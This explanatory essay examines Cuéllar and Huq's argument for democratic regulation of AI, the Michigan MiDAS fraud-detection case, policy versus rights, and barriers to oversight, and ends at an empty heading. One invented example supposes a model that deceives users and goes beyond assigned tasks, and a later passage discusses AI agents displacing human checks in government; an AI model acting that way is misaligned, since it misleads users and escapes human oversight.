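# Cuéllar and Huq's case for the democratic regulation of artificial intelligence

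## The essay and its argument against leaving AI to company rules

*The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* is an essay by two American legal scholars, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Aziz Huq. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a centre at Columbia University that works on free speech, published it on 31 January 2022. Cuéllar and Huq think that public institutions can regulate artificial intelligence and often should. In their view, a regulator should examine the whole system, including the software, the staff who use it and the chances to appeal, and should ask what policy that system carries out before asking whose rights it violates.

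AI was already widely used in American public life when Cuéllar and Huq wrote. Roughly four in ten adults got news through Facebook's feed, which an algorithm arranges. About 60 police forces had adopted PredPol, a tool that predicts where crimes will occur over the next 12 hours, and 64 civilian federal agencies used a total of 157 AI tools. The essay predates ChatGPT by ten months, so its main examples are feeds, fraud detectors, risk scores for judges and smart watches rather than the conversational models that now dominate the subject.

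### How the essay came about

The essay started as a paper for *Data and Democracy*, an online symposium that the Knight First Amendment Institute held on 15 and 16 October 2020. Amy Kapczynski, a Yale law professor then visiting the Institute, organised it, and the Law and Political Economy Project at Yale Law School co-sponsored it. In an early announcement, *Leading Legal Scholars, Technologists to Contribute to Knight Institute Symposium*, the Institute listed Huq alone. His topic was the paradox that proposals to regulate new technologies assume the state can use new powers reliably and responsibly, but weakened institutions may not be able to.

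Before the symposium opened, Cuéllar had joined Huq on the paper, and it was titled "Toward the Democratic Regulation of AI Systems: A Prolegomenon". Huq discussed it under that title on the Institute's *Data and Democracy Podcast*. This 2020 paper preceded the published essay and had a more tentative title. When Kapczynski introduced the resulting series in the Institute's *Data and Democracy* in November 2021, she still listed their contribution as forthcoming. Huq's paradox remains in the final version, but as one obstacle among several.

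Both authors had firsthand experience of public institutions. The LPE Project's *Data and Democracy* (2020) lists Cuéllar under both Stanford Law School and the California Supreme Court, where he was then a justice. He had earlier worked on regulatory policy in the Obama White House, and by the time the essay came out he was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has doubts about leading with rights, but he has experience litigating them. He represented civil liberties claimants before he taught, according to his profile at the Institute, *Aziz Z. Huq*.

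### What a learning tool does

Cuéllar and Huq borrow their definition of AI from the mathematician Hannah Fry: "You give the machine data, a goal and feedback" and leave it to find the best route to the goal. They keep the definition loose because the techniques change quickly and vary widely, from something close to the regression analysis of a college statistics course to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a task by trial and error. Most of the tools nevertheless work in roughly the same way.

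A tool begins with training data. These may be old records, such as medical files or a city's crime reports, or data the program produces itself, for example by playing many games of chess. From the data the tool builds a model, a formula that turns the known facts about a case into an estimate of something unknown. A cost function guides this process by setting which errors the model should avoid and how much each one counts. The tool then applies the model to cases outside the training data, whose outcomes people don't already know.

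Cuéllar and Huq give the example of a tool that predicts, from employment history and demographic details, who will succeed as a teacher. A false positive is a candidate the tool wrongly marks as promising, and a false negative is a good teacher it misses.

An example with invented figures shows how the cost function works. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 300 of them would teach well. A cautious version of the tool picks 150 people, 140 of them good, which makes 10 false positives and 160 false negatives. A generous version picks 350, 260 of them good, which makes 90 false positives and 40 false negatives. If both errors count the same, the generous version is better, with 130 errors against 170. If a bad hire counts three times as much as a lost good teacher, the cautious version is better, with a weighted total of 190 against 310, but the school turns away 120 more people who would have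 taught well. The applicants and the data are the same in both cases, and the data cannot determine what the weight should be.

### Critics without a remedy

Somebody has to make that choice, and the people it affects may never learn of it. By 2022 many books had raised similar alarms. Cuéllar and Huq cite several with respect, but they complain that the critics describe the harm and then stop. In a 2015 book on digital exposure, the legal theorist Bernard Harcourt recommends self-protection, urging individuals to "diminish our own visibility" and "encrypt better". Shoshana Zuboff, who argues that technology companies use intimate data to manipulate people's preferences, looks to "law" for a remedy but doesn't say what the law would contain or where it would come from.

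The complaint against Harcourt is easy to support. Encryption protects the people who use it, but it doesn't help someone claiming unemployment benefit from a state that runs every claim through a fraud detector, because that person cannot opt out. Zuboff's answer is at least on the right scale, but a statute needs an agency or a court to enforce it, with staff who understand what they are examining, and Cuéllar and Huq want to know who would fill those roles.

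Cuéllar and Huq overstate the lack of proposed remedies, since others had offered some, including at the same symposium. Frank Pasquale argued there for licences and for bans on especially dangerous tools, and Julie Cohen drew on the audits and stress tests of bank regulation, as Kapczynski's introduction records. In their notes, Cuéllar and Huq credit Andrew Tutt's 2017 proposal for a federal agency for algorithms modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. Fewer writers had examined how regulation would fare in existing American institutions, with their limited budgets and overlapping powers, which is the subject of most of the essay.

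### The argument against company rule

If nobody supplies such an account, Cuéllar and Huq fear, companies will do the governing. They give this argument about two sentences. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Without a careful analysis of how democratic regulation of AI would work on the ground, the most likely outcome is government by private, corporate bodies.
2. These bodies act outside law that a democracy has made.
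3. Power over the public that does not rest on such law has doubtful authority.
4. So if the practical question goes unanswered, bodies of doubtful authority will probably govern AI.

Their one example is "Facebook's 'Supreme Court'", a nickname for the Oversight Board, which Facebook created to review its decisions about which posts to take down and funds through a trust. Facebook must follow the Board's rulings on single posts but not its advice on general policy. Cuéllar and Huq say they respect some of the Board's members, but they object to where its power comes from, calling such bodies "corporate simulacra operating beyond the shadow of democratically created law". A further problem, which they do not mention, is that the Board has no binding say over the algorithm that decides what billions of people see, the part of Facebook that troubles them most.

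The essay gives no evidence for its prediction that companies will fill the space, though others had made the same prediction before. *Administering Artificial Intelligence* (Solow-Niederman, 2019) warned of "an era of private governance" because large firms dominate the development of AI, and recommended that governments regulate the data that go into it. The essay's claim that corporate bodies act beyond the reach of democratic law is too strong. Corporate law lets a company set up such a board, contract law binds users to its terms, and statutes determine what a platform is liable for. Cuéllar and Huq themselves stress elsewhere in the essay that law plays a large part in constructing economic and technical systems. A weaker claim, that the law permits these bodies even though no legislature wrote their rules and voters cannot remove the people who did, would support their argument equally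 well.

Cuéllar and Huq say very little about the idea that democratic law confers an authority which company rules lack. They put aside the question of what counts as a democracy and use the word in its everyday American sense, for the form of government practised in the United States since the civil rights movement opened the vote to Black citizens. They write that economic inequality, polarisation and a polluted public sphere all mar it, and that democracies that prevail do so by "muddling through". A reader who thinks that money has already captured American government will therefore find little in the essay to show why its rules deserve more deference than Facebook's. Their conclusion is modest enough to survive this objection. They write that private regulatory power raises "difficult normative questions" about legitimacy, which is a weaker claim than saying it is illegitimate.

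### What companies can say in reply

Companies know their own systems and can act on that knowledge faster than any legislature. Suppose a developer tests a new model a few weeks before its planned release and finds that it deceives users and goes beyond the tasks they give it. The company can shelve the model that same day. A public regulator would need access to the model, people able to test it and the legal power to stop it before the release date.

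Hadfield and Clark wrote *Regulatory Markets* (2023) while they held posts at OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. They accept that legislatures and regulators lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into legal requirements. But they also argue that relying heavily on self-regulation fails to make companies answer to those demands, and they propose that governments require firms to buy oversight from private regulators.

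Cuéllar and Huq do not address the case for company rule, so any answer on their behalf is inferred from the text. They would probably concede the facts behind it, since they write that much of the innovation happens in private firms, that intellectual property rights often hide the results, and that democratic responses are often "tardy". But knowing a system well is different from having the authority to decide which of its risks the public should bear. The developer in the invented case writes the standard, runs the tests, and can lower the standard. It has good commercial reasons not to, because a model that deceives its users is a poor product. Facebook's feed is a harder test of self-regulation, because the company gains from the time people spend on the site, while other people bear much of the harm when the feed steers users towards conspiracy groups.

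Cuéllar and Huq might add that speed is not always a virtue. *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, their companion essay from spring 2022, considers governments that write AI into their own rules. It suggests that the friction of courts and politics may be of some use, because it can make arguments about what regulation is for more nuanced. This applies to companies too, but only to a degree. If a dangerous model is weeks from release and a statute is years away, the company's rules will govern in the meantime, regardless of where they came from.

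So the reply shows that company rules are useful, and perhaps indispensable for now, but not that they are enough. The essay's argument doesn't require abolishing them. The political scientist Markus Furendal and a co-author reach a similar position on global AI governance. They argue that technology companies may strengthen accountability and transparency, but currently lack the right kind of authority to make that governance democratic.

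Cuéllar has since taken posts at Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. On 21 January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that he had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that selects members of the company's board and advises its leadership. Trustees have no financial stake in the company. Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026) reported that in August he left the Stanford research centre he had led since July to become Anthropic's first Chief Global Affairs Officer, in charge of its policy work and relations with governments. He stepped down from the Trust to take the job. "Democracies must set the terms on which this technology advances," Cuéllar said in Anthropic's announcement, adding that no place was more consequential for shaping that work than Anthropic.

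### The steps of the essay

Cuéllar and Huq discuss company self-government mainly in the essay's introduction. They next argue that a regulator should regulate the "AI system", which they define as a learning tool together with the institution that uses it. Their main example is MiDAS, a Michigan program that falsely accused some 40,000 people of benefit fraud. They then argue that the policy such a system carries out is usually a better starting point than the rights it may infringe.

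The middle of the essay deals with obstacles. Institutional barriers, such as scarce expertise and corporate lobbying, lie in the state and its politics. Cuéllar and Huq use the term "ontological barriers" for the worry that AI shapes people's preferences so deeply that democratic choice about AI loses its meaning. They suspect that the institutional barriers are harder to overcome, though most critics dwell on the ontological ones. The last part discusses remedies, including public education, organised pressure from workers and users, and legal duties to disclose what a system does. They try out their approach on social media moderation and wearable medical devices, and offer the results as "tentative sketches".

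## Regulating AI systems as policy rather than through individual rights

### An AI system and its five features

Cuéllar and Huq call an AI system a "sociotechnical embodiment of public policy". The term covers the learning tool and the institution around it, including the screens on which people enter and read information. They take their definition of policy from *The Policy State* (2017), by the political scientists Karen Orren and Stephen Skowronek. A policy is a commitment to a goal or course of action, made with authority on behalf of a group, with guidelines for achieving it. A company can have a policy in this sense, so Facebook's feed counts as an AI system, although few people would call it public policy.

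Such systems tend to share five features, which Cuéllar and Huq describe as points of leverage for a regulator, though they mostly don't say what a regulator would do with each.

Whoever builds an AI system claims that it does some good. Facebook wants its feed to keep people engaged with the site, and Michigan wanted its fraud detector, MiDAS, to help shrink the welfare state. Someone had to define each system's task, and each definition excluded others. A state can treat unemployment insurance as spending to hold down or as a way to keep up demand in a recession. A regulator can reopen that choice, for example by grading the system on how many eligible people it pays on time as well as on how much fraud it finds.

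Many AI systems also inform decisions that several people make together. A risk score at a bail hearing combines what probation officers, prosecutors and judges know, and may change how much influence each of them has. The regulator can decide how much weight the score carries and who may overrule it.

The interface also involves value judgements. A designer can give the judge one number that combines the risks of violent crime, non-violent crime and flight, or three separate numbers. A judge who sees a single 8 out of 10 may jail someone who is likely to miss a court date but is not dangerous. A rule requiring separate scores could change that outcome without changing the model.

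The public delegates power to officials, who then rely on code whose goal they may not know. Making that code transparent requires choosing what to disclose, because different people need different information. An official needs the reasons for a single result, while an auditor needs the error rates across thousands of results. A regulator can require disclosure of either or both.

Finally, many systems change after they go into use. When Google adjusts its search engine to stop returning racist results, it changes what counts as a good result. A regulator can require new tests after such a change, even when its aim is good. Cuéllar and Huq cite research in which hate speech detection tools were far more likely to flag posts by Black Twitter users than posts by white users.

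### How MiDAS accused people

Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in 2013, under Governor Rick Snyder. The system replaced a 30-year-old mainframe and cost about $44 million. Robert Charette writes in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the agency wanted to pay benefits only to people who deserved them, handle claims faster, and cut more than 400 workers, about a third of its staff.

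The best account of how MiDAS worked comes from *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a suit that former claimants brought against the state's contractors and several officials. MiDAS looked for mismatches between the wages employers reported and what claimants had said. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who had opted for electronic messages had 10 days to answer, and those on paper had 14. MiDAS had no way to tell a lie from an error, but it made a finding of intentional fraud whenever a claimant failed to answer. It did the same for certain multiple-choice answers, even when the claimant also said that the mistake was unintentional.

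The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the sum. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days and didn't pay, it intercepted tax refunds and then garnished wages. Many people learned of the accusation only after the deadline had passed. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, had largely stopped reading the agency's messages because she was no longer claiming benefits. The agency demanded $7,095 in overpaid benefits from her, plus a penalty of $28,380.

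The agency had rejected some advice that would have helped. CSG, a consulting firm it had hired, suggested that MiDAS only recommend decisions for a human examiner to review, and that the questionnaire explain the consequences of not responding. But CSG also advised the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud, and to give claimants fewer answer choices that would lead to a finding of honest error.

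Charette reports that the number of suspected fraudsters rose fivefold. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off the automated fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. It reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The computer alone had decided 40,195 of the cases, and reviewers reversed 85 percent of those findings. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, and reviewers reversed 44 percent of those. The gap suggests that human involvement helped, but the comparison is imperfect because the cases that reached an investigator may have differed from the start and staff could apply the same rules as the computer.

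Together that makes about 44,000 reversals. The usual figure of 40,000 people falsely accused is a fair approximation, since some people had more than one case. Most of them had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat, so the accusations of fraud were false even though they owed the money.

### What the records correct

Cuéllar and Huq write that MiDAS had "a denial rate of 93 percent", but the figure is the share of fraud findings that an early review found to be wrong, not the share of claims that MiDAS refused. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts as 20,965 of 22,427 findings. Governing's *Michigan’s Ineffective Unemployment System Is Nothing New*, one of the essay's sources, correctly calls the figure an error rate.

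They also write that the agency had only 12 people to resolve fraud allegations and that claimants phoned more than a thousand times a day without getting through. But both details come from a June 2020 article in Governing, when the state had just frozen 340,000 accounts during the pandemic, nearly five years after the automated findings stopped. The same article has better evidence for the earlier period in a 2016 state audit, which found that the agency failed to answer 89 percent of its calls.

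A larger problem is that MiDAS, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes it, did not learn. The court calls it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency wrote and a contractor coded. Under the loose definition that Cuéllar and Huq borrow from Hannah Fry, a learning tool finds its own way to a goal, and a rule that treats silence as fraud doesn't seem to fit even that. Their main example of an AI system is therefore probably not one by their own definition. Their remark that the governor's policy lay "buried in the cost function" also cannot be right, because these rules had no cost function.

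The mistake weakens their argument less than one might expect. The harm came from the questionnaire, the deadlines, the penalties and the unanswered phones, which would have caused the same harm if MiDAS had been a model trained on millions of records. A regulator whose remit covered only machine learning could not have regulated MiDAS. But the case can't show how a regulator should deal with a tool that learns its rules from data.

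### The argument for asking about policy first

Cuéllar and Huq contrast policy with rights, again in Orren and Skowronek's terms. A right is a claim that one person may make on the action of another, enforceable in court. Their case for putting policy first runs roughly as follows:

1. A change to an AI system changes results across the whole population that the system judges.
2. A right links one claimant to one duty-holder and need not take account of anybody else.
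3. Courts, which enforce rights, are bad at disputes in which one change affects many people in different ways.
4. The value judgements in a system are spread over its whole design, so a single dealing between the state and one person doesn't contain them.
5. A regulator should therefore ask first what policy the system carries out, and only then whose rights it violates.

The second premise rests on the work of Wesley Hohfeld, an early twentieth-century legal theorist who sorted legal relations into pairs. If a claimant has a right to a hearing, the agency has a duty to give her one. That pair leaves out the claimants behind her in the queue, who may wait longer because of her hearing.

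For the third premise, Cuéllar and Huq draw on the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who called such disputes "polycentric" and compared them to a spider's web, in which pulling one strand changes the tension throughout. One of Fuller's examples is a will that leaves a collection of paintings to two museums in equal shares. Whether a museum should get a given painting depends on which others it gets, so a judge can't settle the matter one painting at a time.

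In an invented example of how this applies to a fraud detector, a state receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent, and a tool gives each claim a suspicion score. The state has to choose the score above which it accuses the claimant, and decide how well to run its appeals office. A working office contacts people before taking their money and clears nine in ten of those wrongly flagged. A failing office sends notices that people don't read, doesn't answer the phone, and clears one in ten.

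| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims caught | 180 | 120 |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 20 | 80 |
| Honest claimants wrongly flagged | 980 | 196 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 84% | 62% |
| Honest claimants penalised, working appeals office | 98 | about 20 |
| Honest claimants penalised, failing appeals office | 882 | about 176 |

Without the appeals office, the high threshold spares 784 honest people but misses 60 more frauds than the low one, so the low threshold makes sense only if a missed fraud is worse than about 13 false accusations. Individual rights don't determine how many false accusations are as bad as one missed fraud. A court can rule that the state owed a wrongly flagged woman a hearing, but if it raises the threshold to spare her, it also affects hundreds of people who are not part of the case.

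Depending on whether the appeals office works, the same 980 errors leave either 98 or 882 honest people with a penalty. A low threshold with a working office penalises fewer honest people than a high threshold with a failing one, and it also catches more fraud. An inspector who tested only the software would probably recommend the high threshold without checking whether the appeals office works. The working office costs more because it has to review 1,160 flagged cases instead of 316, and even the people it clears have a worrying few weeks. Still, this comparison is the strongest reason I can reconstruct from the numbers for regulating the system rather than the tool.

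Cuéllar and Huq go too far when they write that efforts to reduce false negatives are "mathematically certain" to change the false positives. That is roughly true for a fixed model, where only the threshold can change, but a better model can reduce both kinds of error. With more accurate wage data, the same state might catch 180 frauds and wrongly flag only 196 people.

Something like this happened in Michigan. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains 6,872 reversals among cases with some staff involvement. In 72 percent of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March appeared to have done both at once. Weekly figures would have prevented those accusations without letting any real fraud through.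 The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice, which corrected it for everyone at once. The essay doesn't mention this case, though it is good evidence for the policy approach.

### What the lawsuits achieved

People accused of fraud through MiDAS also sued over their rights, with considerable success. The federal suit *Zynda v. Arwood* ended in early 2017 with a settlement in which the state agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and review the fraud findings made with it. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency maintained in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) that the agreement mostly codified changes it had already made. It had indeed begun reviewing cases in 2016, so the $20.8 million in refunds that followed can't all be credited to the suit. Still, the settlement bound the agency to procedures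 that protected every claimant, and Michigan later passed a law against fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies.

The second suit sought compensation. The agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910 and took his tax refund even though he had protested on time. Months later, it decided that he had done nothing wrong and returned the money. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), decided six months after the essay came out, four of the seven justices held that people can sue the state for money when it violates their right to due process under the Michigan constitution. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a remedy. The third objected to the majority's new test and would have refused damages in this case under an older one. The state settled for $20 million, and a court gave final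 approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

These outcomes are evidence against the second and third premises. Even if a right links two parties, a class action joins thousands of such pairs in one case, and American judges have overseen whole school districts and prison systems to enforce individual rights. Michigan has since settled another class action, over the collection of overpaid benefits during the pandemic. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025) reports a settlement of $55 million for more than 23,000 workers, and credits the case with prompting plainer instructions and better technology. The right to due process also covers much more than the software. Notice and a hearing account for most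 of the difference between the working appeals office in the example and the failing one.

But the suits were slow and left many people out. Payments in Bauserman's case came more than eight years after the automated findings stopped, and Bridge Michigan counted just over 3,000 people who would share them. An earlier ruling on filing deadlines had reduced the number who qualified. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit cleared the agency's supervisors because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the procedures violated any clearly established law. That is harder to show when the technology is new, because there are fewer earlier cases to cite.

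Cuéllar and Huq emphasize that no court decided whether a state should charge fourfold penalties or cut a third of its staff. They accept that the due process challenge succeeded, but say it didn't express many people's worry that the governor was using the system to starve the welfare state. They are right that a hearing can't settle that question, though this may not have mattered to Bauserman as long as he kept his refund.

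Discrimination law also complicates the claim that rights deal only with pairs. Under American employment law, a test that screens out a much larger share of Black applicants than white ones can be illegal even if nobody intended that effect, unless the employer can justify the test. Lawyers prove this by comparing groups, much as an auditor of an AI system would. But the law protects only certain groups. If MiDAS had made its errors evenly across race and sex, discrimination law would not have protected the people the system accused, even though it had made them into a new disadvantaged group.

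### Majorities, minorities and the place of rights

A policy approach treats the 980 false accusations as one harm to weigh against others. That is reasonable if everyone runs a similar risk, but voters may accept many errors that fall on somebody else. People who claim unemployment benefit are a minority in most years and are seldom popular. The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely argued in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) that courts should step in where the political process shuts minorities out, and Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, has applied this argument to AI.

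In Michigan the politicians also had money at stake. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the fund that received the penalties and interest had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million, and that the legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the budget. The same legislature approved reforms to the fraud process that week, so it did not ignore complaints. But a claimant would have been unwise to rely on the legislature alone, and a right that a court will enforce doesn't depend on the legislature's goodwill.

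Cuéllar and Huq have a partial answer. They don't deny "entirely" that thinking about rights is useful, and they say only that the question about policy is "almost always" the better one. That question includes who gains and loses power, and whether the system deepens hierarchies of race, gender and class. A regulator who asked it honestly would notice errors that fell on a minority, but would not be obliged to stop them. In that respect, the essay offers the minority less than a right would.

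Other scholars have raised similar doubts about individual rights on different grounds. Salomé Viljoen, in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), starts from the fact that companies can use data about one person to draw conclusions about similar people. If a woman agrees to share her shopping history, a firm may use it to guess that strangers with similar habits are pregnant. She can't consent on their behalf, and giving her ownership of the data doesn't help them either. Viljoen concludes that decisions about data need democratic institutions that can represent everyone affected. Her argument supports Cuéllar and Huq's first two premises whether or not MiDAS was a learning tool.

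Yiyang Mei and Matthew Sag argue in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) that the EU's data protection law and its AI Act use the language of rights as cover for tools that manage systemic risk and keep institutions stable. If they are right, Europe already does much of what Cuéllar and Huq recommend, even though its constant references to fundamental rights make it look like a counterexample. Their reading seems more convincing for the AI Act, which mostly sorts systems by risk and puts duties on the companies that make and use them, than for the data protection law, which gives people enforceable rights, including some protection against decisions made solely by a machine.

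The order of questions that Cuéllar and Huq propose is a sound way to find out what is wrong with a system. An official who had asked in 2013 what policy MiDAS carried out could have found the quarterly averaging and the rule about silence before either harmed anyone. Rights matter most when the official finds such practices and the state decides to keep them.

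## The obstacles to democratic control and the authors' answer

### Institutional barriers

An official who wants to know what policy an AI system carries out needs records, staff who can interpret them and enough political support to act on the answer. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Cuéllar and Huq doubt that American governments can count on all three. They suspect that other critics neglect these institutional barriers because the details of designing regulation are dull.

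Governments have had to catch up with new technologies before, including early aircraft and electricity. Cuéllar and Huq think AI is harder to keep up with because computing power is growing so fast at a manageable cost, and because the same methods spread to very different uses. An inspector who has learned how a fraud detector goes wrong still knows little about a tool that reads mammograms.

During the Cold War, the American government was closely involved in developing nuclear power and remote sensing, so it had people who understood them. But companies now own the big datasets and computers that AI research needs, and they can often keep the results secret. Even outsiders who get to see a tool may be unable to work out why it gives the answers it does, or what difference it makes inside a larger business.

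The harm can be hard to see too. A victim of police violence can describe what happened, but someone turned down by an algorithm can't tell whether it treats others the same way. Suppose a benefits tool wrongly refuses 2 percent of eligible men and 4 percent of eligible women. In an office that handles 50 of each, it will wrongly refuse about one man and two women, a difference that could easily be chance. Across a state with 100,000 of each, it wrongly refuses 2,000 men and 4,000 women, but only someone with the statewide records can find that pattern. Cuéllar and Huq point out that there is no agreed standard for how large a gap is too large. This barrier is probably easier to overcome than the others. Drug regulators have a similar problem because one patient's recovery proves little, so they make manufacturers run trials and hand over the results.

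State and local agencies often can't afford the experts they need. The federal government is better off, and the essay cites a finding that agencies built 53 percent of their non-military AI tools in-house. But inspecting a company's tool is harder than building one, because the company holds the code and the data. An agency without its own experts may have to rely on what the seller tells it. The law professor Elizabeth Joh has described surveillance technology makers' influence over the police departments that buy their products. Technology companies also lobby heavily. In 2017 they spent nearly as much on lobbying as the defence and telecommunications industries, and more than commercial banks, according to research by Pawel Popiel that Cuéllar and Huq cite.

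Fear of losing to China discourages regulation as well. The investor Kai-Fu Lee has argued that China has the advantage in data, entrepreneurs and supportive policy, and American officials who believe this may see any restraint as helping a rival. But China also restrains its own companies. In March 2022, a month after the essay came out, Chinese rules took effect that make companies register influential recommendation algorithms with the government and let users switch off personalised suggestions. The rules also serve censorship, so they are a poor model for a democracy, but they show that a country can regulate AI while competing in it.

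### The paradox of state power

A government that overcame these barriers would have more engineers, more data and more power over companies, and it could use all of them against its own citizens. Cuéllar and Huq call this a paradox, because regulating AI takes a stronger state, but a state that is better at using AI is more of a threat to its people. China's government already uses facial recognition and automated censorship to suppress dissent.

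Cuéllar and Huq think the paradox disappears if a state has enough technical skill and firmly obeys the law when it first has to deal with AI. But states don't choose when that happens. In China, AI arrived at a convenient time for leaders who wanted to consolidate one-party rule. Cuéllar and Huq leave the reader to decide where the United States falls, which they call "a useful exercise in self-criticism", borrowing a phrase from the Maoists.

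The paradox applies to some kinds of regulation much more than others. An agency that tests chatbots needs engineers and access to company records, but not street cameras or a file on every citizen. The danger is greater when a government uses AI to apply its own rules, or when a leader can turn a regulator's powers to another purpose. For example, if an agency can block the release of unsafe models, a president who can dismiss its leaders might threaten to hold up a company's next model until the company's chatbot stops criticising the government. The company might give in even if the agency's engineers had found nothing wrong with the model.

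In their companion essay, *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, Cuéllar and Huq imagine a pollution law that lets an algorithm set the emissions limit and adjust it as factories and their customers respond. They also imagine a law that protects a bank from liability for money laundering if the bank runs a detection tool that the regulator keeps up to date. Such tools could adapt to events that legislators didn't foresee and leave officials less room to weaken a law they dislike. The designer would also have to state the law's goal exactly, in a cost function, which could give the public a chance to argue about it. In the main essay, however, Cuéllar and Huq worry that a cost function can hide a policy. It can do either, depending on whether the government publishes the function and explains it in ordinary language.

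A badly chosen goal could do harm for years. If the pollution algorithm aims to cut a state's average emissions as cheaply as possible, it may tighten the limit everywhere except at one old plant where filters are expensive. The average would fall, but people living beside that plant would breathe the same bad air. Cuéllar and Huq suggest regular audits for bias, with repeal of the rule as a possible penalty, and "tripwires" against abuses such as unlawful coercion. They also imagine a federal agency that would find, test and audit these tools and hear complaints about them. They raise another concern, that a law that updates itself may prolong the influence of legislators whom voters have since replaced, and an audit wouldn't solve that problem.

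*AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (Lazar and Cuéllar, 2025) is more pessimistic than Cuéllar's earlier work with Huq. It discusses AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks for someone with little supervision. A president's orders currently pass through human officials, who can object or delay. That check would disappear if agents built to follow instructions ran much of the civil service or the army. Designers could design agents to refuse some orders, but Lazar and Cuéllar note that this isn't the default and has its own risks.

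In a July 2026 interview with Selcuk Gultasli, published as *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding*, Huq said that the most significant public uses of AI that researchers have studied are in criminal law, social control and national security, where the state coerces people, often in secret. But the state also depends on a few companies, such as Amazon for computing and Palantir for prediction. The 2022 essay described a partial trade-off between the dangers of corporate and state control, but if Huq is now right, both kinds of power are growing together. He also found it very hard to name large-scale projects that use AI to help people whom the courts serve badly, one of the benefits hoped for in *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*.

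Huq also largely answered the question about the United States. He blamed the Supreme Court for making democratic backsliding easier, first in 2024 by granting presidents broad immunity from prosecution, and then by its ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that on 29 June 2026 the Court held, six to three, that Congress cannot require a president to have a good reason for dismissing a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Dozens of agencies have similar protections, which now look vulnerable. On the same day, the Court upheld the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve.

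Chief Justice John Roberts defended the decision on democratic grounds, writing that removal keeps officials "accountable to the President, and the President to the people", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. Anyone who objects to Facebook's Oversight Board because voters can't remove its members should take this argument seriously, since voters can't remove a trade commissioner either. But voters judge a president on everything at once, every four years, and a president in a second term won't face them again. Huq worries about what happens between elections. He said that federal prosecutors, who can lose their jobs at any time, had come under immense pressure to bring cases against the president's opponents. If the agency in the invented example were a commission like the FTC, *Slaughter* would make the president's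 threat much more credible.

### Zuboff and the ontological barriers

Democratic control also needs citizens whose choices are their own. Cuéllar and Huq divide the ontological challenge into two worries. One is that AI gives people false beliefs and inauthentic preferences, so their votes no longer express what they want. The other is that the few who own the technology may have the power to decide which options everybody else considers, even if nobody believes anything false.

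Cuéllar and Huq support the worry about false beliefs with Philip Howard's estimate that online advertising by the Vote Leave campaign may have changed the votes of 8 million people in the Brexit referendum. That is hard to believe, because about 17.4 million people voted to leave and the adverts would have had to win over nearly half of them. Lazar and Cuéllar cite a set of 59 randomised experiments on political advertising that found only small effects.

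Shoshana Zuboff's argument in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (2019) doesn't depend on Howard's estimate. She begins with Google, which at first used records of people's searches to improve its search engine. In 2001, under pressure from investors, Google began to use the same kind of records to predict which adverts people would click. Zuboff calls data that a company doesn't need to improve its service "behavioral surplus". Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004, and other companies copied the method. A prediction is most reliable when the company can help make it come true, so Zuboff thinks the pursuit of better predictions leads companies to shape behaviour as well as watch it.

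Zuboff objects above all to the loss of what she calls "decision rights". People used to choose what to reveal about themselves, but companies took that choice away by collecting data in ways designed to escape notice. She says that surveillance capitalism is an economic creation that democracies can regulate or even outlaw, and in *Surveillance capitalism or democracy* (2022) she writes that the democratic order still has the authority to abolish its basic operations. The claim that AI makes democratic choice incoherent therefore goes further than Zuboff does.

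In *Economies of Surveillance* (2020), a long review of Zuboff's book on the subject, Cuéllar and Huq credit her with showing in detail how particular harms arise and with giving a coherent account of the whole data economy. But they accuse her of a "paranoid style", a phrase from the historian Richard Hofstadter, and of neglecting both the technology's benefits and the danger of state control. They also quote Hofstadter's remark that people can advocate a sound programme in the paranoid style, so the charge doesn't show that Zuboff is wrong. Kapczynski, in *The Law of Informational Capitalism*, instead criticises Zuboff for dwelling on individual autonomy and saying too little about monopoly, inequality and self-government.

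### Influence and control

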